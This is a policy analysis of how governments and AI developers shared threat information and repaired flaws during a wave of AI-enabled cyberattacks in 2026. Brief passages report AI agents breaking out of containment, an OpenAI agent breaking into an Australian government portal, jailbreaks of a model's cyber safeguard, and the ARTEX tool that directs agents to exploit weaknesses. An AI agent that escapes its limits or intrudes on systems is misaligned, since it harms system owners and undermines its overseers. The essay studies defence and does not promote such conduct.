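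Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem, and often have no employer to give them the day off. A foundation can represent them in policy discussions, but when the group is discussing a flaw in a particular library, it needs the person who will write the patch.

In 2026 some AI firms did not acknowledge that their agents had broken out until outside researchers discovered it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But a researcher who joins a confidential group may hear in a meeting about something she was about to publish, and then no longer be able to write about it. The group could reduce this risk by agreeing a date after which she is free to publish, or by inviting her only for particular items.

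### What CISA's absence costs

CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, has a part in Gold Eagle. It also shares responsibility with the Treasury and the NSA for setting up classified tests of frontier models under Trump's June order, the Brennan Center noted. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that anyone who searched the order for CISA's name would "see us all over" it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Reports that the agency has been left out refer to different things.

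The Super Intelligence Force is the one body without CISA. Experts cited in Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought CISA's absence could make it harder for the Force to work with operators. CISA may still contribute through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, one of the departments the Force is to coordinate with.

In November the Force discussed how to get operators to report AI-powered attacks, but it may lack CISA's knowledge of what they already report. Operators' security teams have often looked to CISA to pass on warnings and help them decide what to do first, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the Force designs a new scheme without asking CISA what it receives, a town's water company that already reports attacks to the agency may have to send the same facts to a second office in a different format. A company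 with only two IT staff may well do neither report properly.

Before the Force existed, companies were already unsure whom to share threat intelligence with. An industry source said in May that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made this harder to know, in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security had also removed an alternative channel in 2025 by abolishing an advisory council on critical infrastructure, after which operators had far fewer conversations with officials and some telecoms projects stopped, SC Media's *Experts* reported. The administration had promised an AI-ISAC as a new channel, but in February it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

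CISA also had to wait for Mythos Preview. It had no access in April, although the NSA was using the model and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly examining it. CISA obtained full access in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. Even then, the White House cyber office had set no clear rules for using it, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). CISA advises water companies, but until June it could not run the model on their control software.

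The missing seat is not the only cause of this. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, and by May it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. Andersen joined early White House calls about Mythos, but another industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. A place on the Force would give CISA a chance to say that a plan won't work for small utilities, but it would not supply the staff to visit them.

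The value of a place on the Force is also unclear. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the new role carried, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. On 23 November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity*, reported that Clayton would also run the cyber office while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation as its director. This may fill part of the gap, because the office has dealt with technology companies throughout the year. But it also puts the head of American intelligence in charge of the civilian alternative for operators who worry about sharing information with spies.

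### Members without the model

American agencies could at least negotiate with a company in their own country. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April the White House budget office was telling agencies it was looking into whether they could use Mythos. Foreign governments were further from getting access. In May, Japan's three largest banks were still seeking access to the model, even though they sat in the same working group as Anthropic's Japanese unit.

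Tan Kiat How told Singapore's parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. In CNA's *CSA tasks critical information infrastructure leaders to review cyber risks*, he conceded that "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves". Officials relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with partners who had access. They could learn from these that Mythos was dangerous, but not whether it could break into the software that runs Singapore's power stations.

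Canada did get access, but only briefly. In June its government confirmed that it was using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to test government and other critical systems, Global News reported. Soon afterwards the US government told Anthropic not to give foreigners access to the model.

### The order of 12 June

The order, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June, was an "is-informed letter". The US Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees. The requirement applied to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's California office as well as to a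 bank in Tokyo.

Late that night, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company did so to ensure compliance. The order was aimed at foreigners, but American defenders lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to establish the nationality of everyone behind its accounts.

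The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it. Anthropic said officials had not given it specific details of their concern. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed someone could bypass the safeguard that stopped people using Fable 5 to find software flaws. Lawyers questioned the government's power to issue the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export law, because Lutnick was using rules on the transfer of sensitive technology to restrict people who merely used a model.

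Ten days into the suspension, the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their joint warning, which encouraged companies to use AI to defend themselves. At the time, Anthropic's customers in all five countries, including the United States, had no access to its two newest models, although other companies' models remained available. It is unclear whether foreign organisations could still use the older Mythos Preview, because published descriptions of the order differ on which models it covered.

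Access came back in stages. On 27 June Anthropic announced that it could return Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign governments had to wait until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

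According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic promised to add classifiers to block harmful cyber requests, give the US government access to models before release, and share information about jailbreaks and misuse. For some weeks, the classifiers would also divert a number of routine coding requests to an older model. Customers abroad therefore got back a somewhat more restrictive product, on terms their governments had no part in negotiating.

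British testers ran into a similar obstacle because they needed Washington's permission to test frontier models. The AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world, examined Mythos Preview in April, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. The magazine gave no date or legal basis for the block, so it may have resulted from the June order or a separate measure. On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

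### When the model and the decision are both abroad

Working groups in Ottawa and Singapore have no say in whether Washington grants an export licence. A stronger contract with Anthropic would not have helped either, because a company cannot promise to ignore its own government. Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody for the suspension but saw it as a lesson about "overreliance on certain models", and he wanted Canada and other countries to build their own.

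That would remove the need for permission, but training a frontier model takes money and specialists that most countries lack. Buying from several American developers is easier and protects a country if one company withdraws its product, but it offers much less protection against a department that can send the same letter to all of them.

An open-weight model is a cheaper fallback. A cyber agency that keeps one on its own computers can continue looking for flaws while access to the restricted model is suspended, even if it finds fewer. To use invented figures, if the restricted model would have found 100 serious flaws in a set of government systems and the open one finds 60 of them, the agency misses 40 instead of all 100. The agency would have to practise with the fallback beforehand so that staff aren't learning a new tool during an emergency.

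The results of a search also remain useful after access to the model ends. A team that has Mythos this month should start with the systems whose failure would do the most damage and save the evidence engineers need for repairs, so that it can keep patching if a letter from the US government ends its access.

A country without access to the model can ask a partner to search software for flaws on its behalf. Singapore was already working with organisations that had Mythos, and one of them could check a program that Singapore's power companies use. But Singapore would have to reveal what software its grid runs on, and it could not tell what the partner had missed.

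On the same day as the American order, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to develop ways of testing frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that Microsoft also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. The agreement may improve Singapore's testing methods, including across languages, but it is a weak guarantee of access because Microsoft is an American company and Washington could restrict what it provides abroad as well.

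Allies might gain most by negotiating before the next suspension. By 27 June the Commerce Department had cleared about 100 American organisations, so it can evidently make exceptions for users it trusts. It could agree on a short list of allied cyber agencies and testing institutes that would keep access, or at least regain it in the first stage. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak, which might concern American officials, but a flaw these agencies find in widely used software is likely to be in American systems too.

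Much of the work doesn't depend on access to the model. Singapore's cyber agency wrote to the boards of all owners of critical systems, asking them to review their patching, suppliers and plans for a breach. Tan's argument that the issue was not any single model is right about this preparation, but a minister deciding whether to disconnect a power station still needs to know what a particular model can do to it.

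### When developers advise on their own products

A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer for much of what it knows about it. OpenAI runs its own task force in Australia, where one of its agents broke into the Medicare statistics portal. The company can explain things that nobody else can know, such as what the agent was trying to do and whether its other models behave the same way. But whoever runs a task force can also choose its questions, and OpenAI might naturally focus more on poorly protected government websites than on why it let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the internet.

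A company can give advice that serves its own interests without acting in bad faith. Jason Kwon's advice that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites was sound, but it also moved attention away from OpenAI's mistake and towards a problem the company's products can help with. Australian officials would do well to take the advice and also get a second opinion on what AI developers should change.

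The same difficulty arises with standards. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Since a jailbreak was the reason for the June order, the scale could influence when the US government next intervenes. The companies understand jailbreaks better than most officials do, but they all lose money if the scale makes a suspension more likely.

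Amazon has invested in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and develops competing ones. According to Engadget, it was among the companies that warned the government about jailbreaks before the June order. The warning may have been justified, but the officials who received it needed to know about all three interests.

Officials can also have ties to industry. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* puts the firm's assets under management at more than $45 billion. His former job is a good reason to state publicly which decisions he will stay out of, though it does not show that he favours the firm now.

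The British institute was able to judge Mythos Preview's offensive ability from its own tests, and METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face from outside OpenAI. Both could form their own view because somebody had let them examine the model or the records. Defenders of the developers reply that no one else has the knowledge, which is often true for an unreleased model. But when outsiders know too little, it is often because they have had no access, so their ignorance is a poor argument for leaving the subject to developers.

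A working group therefore needs developers to give evidence and someone who can check it. If the group cannot get a model tested, it can put a developer's claim to a rival, which has the expertise to spot an exaggeration and a commercial motive to point it out. Rivals are less useful for deciding how strictly to regulate all developers. For that, the group could hear the companies' evidence and then ask them to leave before it agrees its advice.

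The Super Intelligence Force has asked the president's council of science advisers to assess the risks of AI in areas including critical infrastructure and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Force will also consult developers. Its own report is due around 12 February, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. The advice will be easier to judge if the Force names the companies that supplied the evidence and notes which of their claims someone else has tested.

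## Does shared information lead to faster repair?

A group can have the right members and access to the model and still get no flaws repaired. A warning prevents harm only if someone reports the threat, the people who run the affected systems understand that it concerns them, someone with authority then decides what to do, engineers make the repair, and someone checks that it worked.

When a hospital receives an email from its cyber agency about a flaw in a file-transfer program, the IT manager has to find out whether the hospital runs the program, perhaps inside a product with a different name. She needs permission to take it offline, and an hour when no ward depends on it. After installing the patch, she should look for signs that somebody got in earlier, which is easy to skip. In June, CISA noted that a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, according to ExecutiveGov's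 *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

Better reporting alone has a limited effect because each step depends on the one before. If each of the five steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), only 33 per cent of warnings would end in a repair that someone has checked (0.8⁵). Perfect reporting would raise that to 41 per cent, whereas getting every step to 90 per cent would raise it to 59 per cent.

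The outcomes that matter are how long it takes to repair a flaw and how much harm is avoided, rather than outputs such as meetings held, members recruited and warnings sent. Repair time is easier to measure than harm avoided, but the result depends on the starting point. For example, measuring from when OpenAI's email reached Services Australia would leave out the 84 days since OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

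Harm avoided is much harder to measure, because nobody sees most of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the number of attempts keeps changing. In another invented example, attackers make 100 attempts in one year and 10 per cent succeed, causing ten breaches. The next year they make 400 attempts and defenders halve the success rate, so breaches double to 20 even though defence has improved. Such a rise in attacks is realistic. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber security, technology and insurance companies about the autumn of 2026, and those reporting a rise put it between 27 per cent and fivefold, according to Khaama Press' *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattacks, Warns of Website*. Some of the companies saw little change in serious incidents.

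### When reports outnumber repairs

A simple backlog shows what sharing can and cannot do. In this invented example, a group's members receive 400 reports of flaws a week and repair 150. The backlog grows by 250 a week, or 1,000 in four weeks. If 30 per cent of the reports are duplicates and the group removes them, as Gold Eagle is meant to do, 280 flaws a week remain. The backlog then grows by 130 a week, or 520 in four weeks. In general,

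*weekly growth = a × (1 − d) − c*

where *a* is the number of reports arriving each week, *d* is the share that are duplicates and *c* is the number of flaws repaired. Removing duplicates roughly halves the growth here, but the backlog shrinks only if members can repair more than 280 flaws a week.

Removing duplicates may also free some labour. If engineers no longer spend an hour reading each of the 120 duplicates, and a repair takes eight hours, they can make 15 more repairs a week. The backlog after four weeks is then 460 instead of 520, so it still grows, but more slowly.

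A group that only shares information can leave its members further behind on repairs. Suppose better sharing uncovers another 50 genuine flaws a week, but members still repair only 150. Even without duplicates, the backlog would grow by 720 in four weeks instead of 520. The extra flaws existed before anyone reported them, so knowing about them doesn't make members less safe. But members become safer only when someone repairs the flaws, and until then they hold a longer list that attackers would want to steal.

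Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), foresaw the problem in October 2025, before Mythos existed. Asked for the most under-appreciated AI threat, he named AI getting very good at revealing flaws that defenders lacked the capacity to sort and respond to. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports that he expected organisations unable to use AI for defence to go through "quite a painful correction", though he expected a net benefit in the end.

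A group can raise *c* only if it does more than pass on reports. One bank can test a patch and share the results so that others can install it sooner. A large software company can lend engineers to a small one. The group can also rank flaws so that members repair the worst first, which makes a long backlog less dangerous. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that the project could help organisations decide what to patch. If they are right, the size of the backlog is a poor measure of success, and it would be better to track how long members take to repair flaws that an attacker can reach and use.

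### Britain's fall from 50 days to eight

The best-documented improvement in repair times comes from a British scanning service. The technology ministry's Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously checks the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. When it finds one, it sends the organisation specific instructions and follows the case until it is resolved. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published on 26 February 2026, reports that the median time to fix a domain-related weakness fell from 50 days to eight.

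These weaknesses concern the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who exploits one can redirect people from a government website to a fake one. Repairing it often means changing a record, which is quicker than testing and installing new software. For other kinds of vulnerability, the median fell from 53 days to 32, a cut of 40 per cent instead of 84. That is still a substantial gain, and it is probably a better guide to what a hospital or bank could expect for ordinary software.

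Ministers have since quoted the more flattering figure without the qualification. In his speech on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited the fall from 50 days to eight as if it covered "identified weaknesses" in general, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

These figures count from when the service alerts an organisation, so they exclude the time a flaw existed before the scanner found it. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest repairs took. Half of the domain weaknesses took more than eight days to fix, and an attacker needs only one of them. The government did not say how many attacks the faster repairs had prevented. The Record observed at the time that threats had escalated far more quickly than the government's defences.

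A working group almost certainly did not cause the improvement. The service grew out of a plan for digital government published in January 2025, and the figures appeared nearly six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It consists mainly of a scanner and officials who follow up until the repair is done. It buys some of its scanning tools from companies, but they do not sit with officials as members of a group. There was no comparison group of public bodies without the service, so some of the fall may have other causes. Still, a service that alerts people, explains the repair and tracks each case could plausibly explain a fall this large, and a working group could copy these steps.

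### The 407 findings

Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the technology ministry, ran something closer to a working group. Every week for a month, it brought together teams from nine government organisations to search their own published code with frontier models, helped by specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the participants identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use. That is about £32 per finding, excluding salaries.

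One finding concerned an automated workflow on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change, and the workflow would run them. The outsider could then have stolen the passwords and keys available to the workflow, and perhaps approved malicious changes to a government service. The usual checks on unknown contributors did not apply because a comment, rather than the proposed change itself, had started the workflow.

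The teams could choose their own methods and adopt one another's best ideas. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's work, and then had a person check every line before reporting a problem. Another ran conventional scanners first, then asked the models whether several small weaknesses could combine into an attack. The organisers concluded that a well-designed process mattered more than having the best model, since many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. That is encouraging for a country without access to the most capable model.

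The results for repair are less clear. The government says teams remediated all the critical weaknesses and patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. Some of the 407 were already harmless because another safeguard covered them. Press coverage of Narayan's speech went further, reporting that more than 400 flaws were found and then patched. He also announced plans to build on two pilots that had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to Woollacott. None of these accounts includes how long the repairs took, so they can't be compared with the scanning service's figures.

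The organisers acknowledged the limit, writing that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". The agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could validate them, and a badly directed search left already stretched security teams with the extra work.

In this case, the flaws were probably found when they were because of the group. It supplied the models, the specialists and a weekly appointment, and participants could see what had worked for others. But its members were public bodies searching code they controlled, so a team that found a flaw could usually repair it without asking another organisation. A bank cannot do that when the flaw is in a supplier's product. GC3 plans to extend the work to closed-source systems, where repairs are more likely to depend on outside suppliers. The time those repairs take would be a better test of whether the method suits a group that includes companies.

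### More flaws found by Japanese banks

Japan's largest banks were reportedly finding about twice as many flaws by August as they had before. This increase measures how well the banks search for flaws. Their customers are safer if the banks repaired the additional flaws, but repair may not have kept up, which would leave the banks with a longer backlog.

The banks also acquired better tools at about the same time. In June, finance minister Satsuki Katayama announced that Mizuho, MUFG and SMBC had become eligible to use advanced AI tools, including Google's. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported that the government and major financial institutions had by then secured access to Mythos, and that OpenAI had promised some banks access to a model built for cyber security. A bank that starts using a much better tool for finding flaws will find more of them whether or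 not it belongs to a working group.

The financial group may deserve some of the credit. Its discussions led to the nine measures of 22 May, under which banks were to identify the software they run and install overdue patches. A bank that did so would have found flaws even without a new model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also in the group, which may have made it easier to negotiate access.

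To separate these causes, the Financial Services Agency could compare banks in the group with similar banks that used the same models but did not take part. That would be difficult in Japan, because small banks take part through their associations and the May request went to the whole sector. More practically, the agency could ask each bank how many serious flaws it had open on 22 May, and how many it found and closed each month after that. Publishing only the totals would give attackers little help.

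### America's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. Agencies assess each flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them full control. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also investigate whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

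According to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, agencies previously had, in most cases, 14 to 21 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. They now have three days, including weekends, to fix the highest-risk flaws. An agency that cannot patch in time may switch off the affected product or disconnect it from the internet, so it can meet the deadline without repairing the flaw.

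CISA officials cited Verizon figures showing how far most organisations are from that speed. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. CISA publishes the list for anyone to read, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

CISA asks agencies to fix some vulnerabilities faster but lets them defer others. At one large agency it analysed, only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, and about 60 per cent could wait until the next system upgrade.

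Postponing repairs is riskier when attackers have capable models, which might combine two unrepaired flaws, as Mythos Preview did with several in Linux. CISA's criteria also rely partly on its list of known exploited flaws, which can lag behind attacks. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) pointed out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The article also called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

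There is no evidence that a working group with companies produced the directive. CISA discussed the timing beforehand with a few federal agencies, and MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies* describes the directive as one of CISA's first major actions under Trump's June order. The White House announced Gold Eagle a month later. CISA could set a deadline because it has legal power over the agencies the directive covers, but it can only encourage a bank or a water company to follow the same timetable.

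It is too early to say whether the order works, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timelines. CISA must report on their progress every year, but only to senior officials. If CISA published a summary, the United States would have repair figures to compare with Britain's, and members of Gold Eagle could compare themselves with the agencies.

### What earlier sharing schemes achieved

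The United States has run large information-sharing schemes for years, with mixed results. Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA operates under the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, lets computers automatically exchange indicators of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. In a 2020 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the scheme had more participants and shared more indicators than in 2016, but had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Few participants contributed indicators, and many indicators came with too little context for recipients to know what to do.

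The number of indicators shared through the scheme also fell later, by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 inspector general's report. An important federal contributor had stopped sending them because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping others. If most of the indicators were of little use, the fall may hardly have affected defenders. The counts can't show whether it did, because they don't measure what anyone did with the indicators.

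The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's programme for planning with companies, faced an early test in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a huge number of programs. Companies and officials exchanged information quickly, and a patch was soon available, but repair was much slower because many organisations didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2022 that one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

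The board also knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j at that time. Information sharing may have helped prevent one, or attackers may have preferred other targets. Either way, organisations spent their time finding and replacing the component, and they would still have had to do this with more warning.

A 2003 economic model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn gives another reason for caution about industry bodies such as ISACs. It showed that companies that share security information can get the same protection for less money, and so may cut their security spending. Each company also has an incentive to use what others contribute while giving little itself. Sharing can still leave everyone better off, but not automatically. A group that wants more repairs may therefore need to ask members to commit staff to them, and to check that members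 share information as well as receive it.

### The attacks on governments in late 2026

Between October and December 2026, the European Commission, Canada and Britain all disclosed attacks on their own systems that they believed involved AI. Several of the groups formed that year had already been working for months, so the attacks offer a rough test of whether the groups helped.

| Target | Detected | When the public learned | What officials did |
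|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 22 October | 19 November | Took several applications offline and restored most of them by 19 November |
| Canada's export permit system | 25 November | 30 November | Took the system offline and restored it on 28 November |
| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | 26 November | 27 November (disruption), 28 November (attack) | Took a range of services offline, several of which were still down on 28 November |

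The Commission confirmed that it was under attack four days after detecting the incident. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that it worked with CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, and informed the data protection supervisor. Outlook India's *AI Used In Cyberattack On European Commission, EU Confirms* relays a Politico report that the Commission also convened its highest internal crisis body, and that the disruption lasted ten days. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reported that some digital tools were still offline almost a month after the attack began. The affected systems reportedly included those for payslips and medical reimbursements.

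Canada's foreign ministry worked with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, other government partners, and privacy and security specialists (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). The breach affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents (Global News, 2026). The defence department also had to take down a recruitment website. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that patching often means suspending a service, because governments now have to act much faster than before (The Canadian Press, *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase*, 2026).

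In Britain, the pensions department investigated the cyberattack with the NCSC and GC3, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). People still received benefits and pensions as normal. GC3's involvement followed an existing procedure. Under that procedure, described in evidence published by UK Parliament, a department's top official has the security team contact GC3, directly or through the NCSC, and ministers can convene the Cobra emergency committee if the problem spreads. Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered an expert-led review and a rapid assessment of defences across government. He believed AI tools had enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that this was not a completed forensic finding.

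All three governments took services offline, the same precaution that Japan's financial group had asked banks to plan for. Standing bodies that existed before Mythos coordinated each response. GC3 dates from a strategy launched in 2022, and the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* describes GC3's purpose as a single response across government to incidents, threats and vulnerabilities. None of the three governments has said that a group with AI developers as members took part. Such a group may have helped in private. Canada's defence minister mentioned work with "domestic and international partners", but that could include almost anyone.

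### Warnings before the attacks

Information about the threat was available before at least one of the attacks was detected. Politico reported that the Commission's attackers used ARTEX, a freely available tool that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them. The FBI later said it had been used in attacks by August at the latest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike described ARTEX publicly on 7 October (Evans, 2026, *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack*), 15 days before the Commission detected the intrusion.

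CERT-EU had also urged EU bodies months earlier to adopt AI in their defences. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* identified flaws in internet-facing software as the highest-impact route into EU institutions for the second year running. CERT-EU issued a specific warning about ARTEX on 5 November, two weeks after the attack on the Commission and eight days before the FBI's notice. Officials who had already been attacked thus helped to warn others, which is the purpose of sharing information. But if the FBI's dating is right, attackers had been using the tool for at least two months by then.

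The Epoch Times (2026) reported that Canada's cyber centre had issued its own advisory earlier in November, warning that AI-assisted attacks on Canadian organisations had been going on for several months. In October the government had also warned of two critical flaws in PHP and restricted access to some websites. Weeks after the advisory, the foreign ministry found its breach. The intruder may have got in before the advisory, or the ministry may have read it and not finished the repairs. The advisory may also have prompted the search that exposed the breach. The government has not published enough detail to tell, and its statement did not link the activity to the European or British attacks (WXXI News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026).

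The British and Canadian agencies agree that many of the weaknesses were familiar. The NCSC found that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks relied on old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that the speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. This suggests, but does not prove, that the victims lacked repair capacity more than warnings. A government gains little when a new group tells it about a flaw it already knows.

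ARTEX also looks for misconfigurations, such as a private page accidentally left open to the internet. A clearinghouse cannot send out a patch for these, because each owner has to correct its own settings. Britain's scanning service is better suited to this because it can find the mistake from outside and tell the owner how to correct it. Britain was attacked despite having that service, but the pensions department has not explained how the attackers got in, so it is unclear whether the service could have found the weakness.

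AI developers might still have been able to help in ways the cyber agencies could not. ARTEX depends on a large language model to direct its agents, and attackers can choose which one to connect. If they used a commercial service, its developer may hold the accounts, the prompts and a list of other systems the attackers were probing. The developer could close the accounts within hours, and CERT-EU could warn the next targets before the attackers reached them. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen the attack. None of the three governments has disclosed which models the attackers used, or whether it asked a developer to check.

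## Can a group formed over one model handle the next?

Most of the groups that governments formed in 2026 were a reaction to Mythos Preview, and most deal only with cyber attacks. Singapore's Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce (FAIRS) is typical. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the taskforce has more than 20 experts and industry leaders from telecoms, media, cyber security and AI. Their job is to speed up responses, strengthen critical systems and spot new attack techniques earlier. Their work is limited to the infocomm and media sector, so they could do little if somebody used a model to grow a dangerous virus.

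A narrow group can act quickly because its members already agree on the problem. Japan's financial group produced nine measures in eight days, and a bank could use them against an attack whichever developer's model the attacker used. Singapore's Tan Kiat How told parliament in May that the threat was a "continuum rather than a step change", according to Computer Weekly's *CSA*. If he is right, a cyber group formed over Mythos can deal with the next hacking model without changing its design, but it will have to work faster.

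Hersman would start with biological threats and expects that cyber threats "won't take center stage for long". A warning about a biological virus would have to reach a health ministry, laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order, and a bank's security chief has no reason to know any of them. Incidents involving AI agents are closer to what the cyber groups already do. The victim fixes the vulnerability as it would after any other intrusion, but somebody also has to find the agent's developer and get the agent stopped.

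In a general group, a security chief who spends a morning on virology will probably send a deputy next time, and every extra member is another person who could leak details of an unpatched flaw.

The encryption findings of early December gave a first indication of how officials and companies handle a threat that, unlike an ordinary software flaw, cannot be patched. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Three government offices issued a joint statement, and eight technology companies backed the government's guidance the same day. A separate order that Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange and until 2035 to finish the whole transition. The article mentions no clearinghouse or sector forum, so direct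 contact between agencies and developers seems to have been enough.

Companies without those contacts learned much less. In Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed it had received a briefing but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." The case was also an easy test, because nobody had to disconnect anything that night.

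Governments can combine small specialist groups with shared emergency contacts and legal terms. A bank and a health ministry, for example, can use the same contacts and terms without attending the same meetings. The specialist groups can do the technical work, as long as the procedure for calling them together does not depend on a particular model.

### What a lasting procedure needs

A procedure can cover every developer if it starts when a model reaches a certain test result. One written only for Mythos is of little use when a rival releases something more capable. OpenAI's safety framework has public levels of this kind. As Computer Weekly describes them, a model rated "High" can attack reasonably well-defended targets or speed up the search for flaws, while a "Critical" model can develop new attacks on critical systems without human help. A government could promise operators a briefing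 when any model reaches the first level, and give selected defenders early access when one reaches the second.

Tests can understate what a model can do, because it may do much better once somebody builds good tools around it, so officials would need to repeat them after release. The EU presumes systemic risk based on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure than test performance but a poorer guide to what a model can do.

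The contact list should start with roles, since people change jobs and go on holiday. It should include whoever is on duty at the developer with the authority to stop a model, and someone at the hospital or power company who can disconnect a system without waiting for the board. An unannounced call at 3 a.m. is an easy way to test the list, and would probably have exposed the weakness of the Australian inbox where OpenAI's warning waited almost 36 hours.

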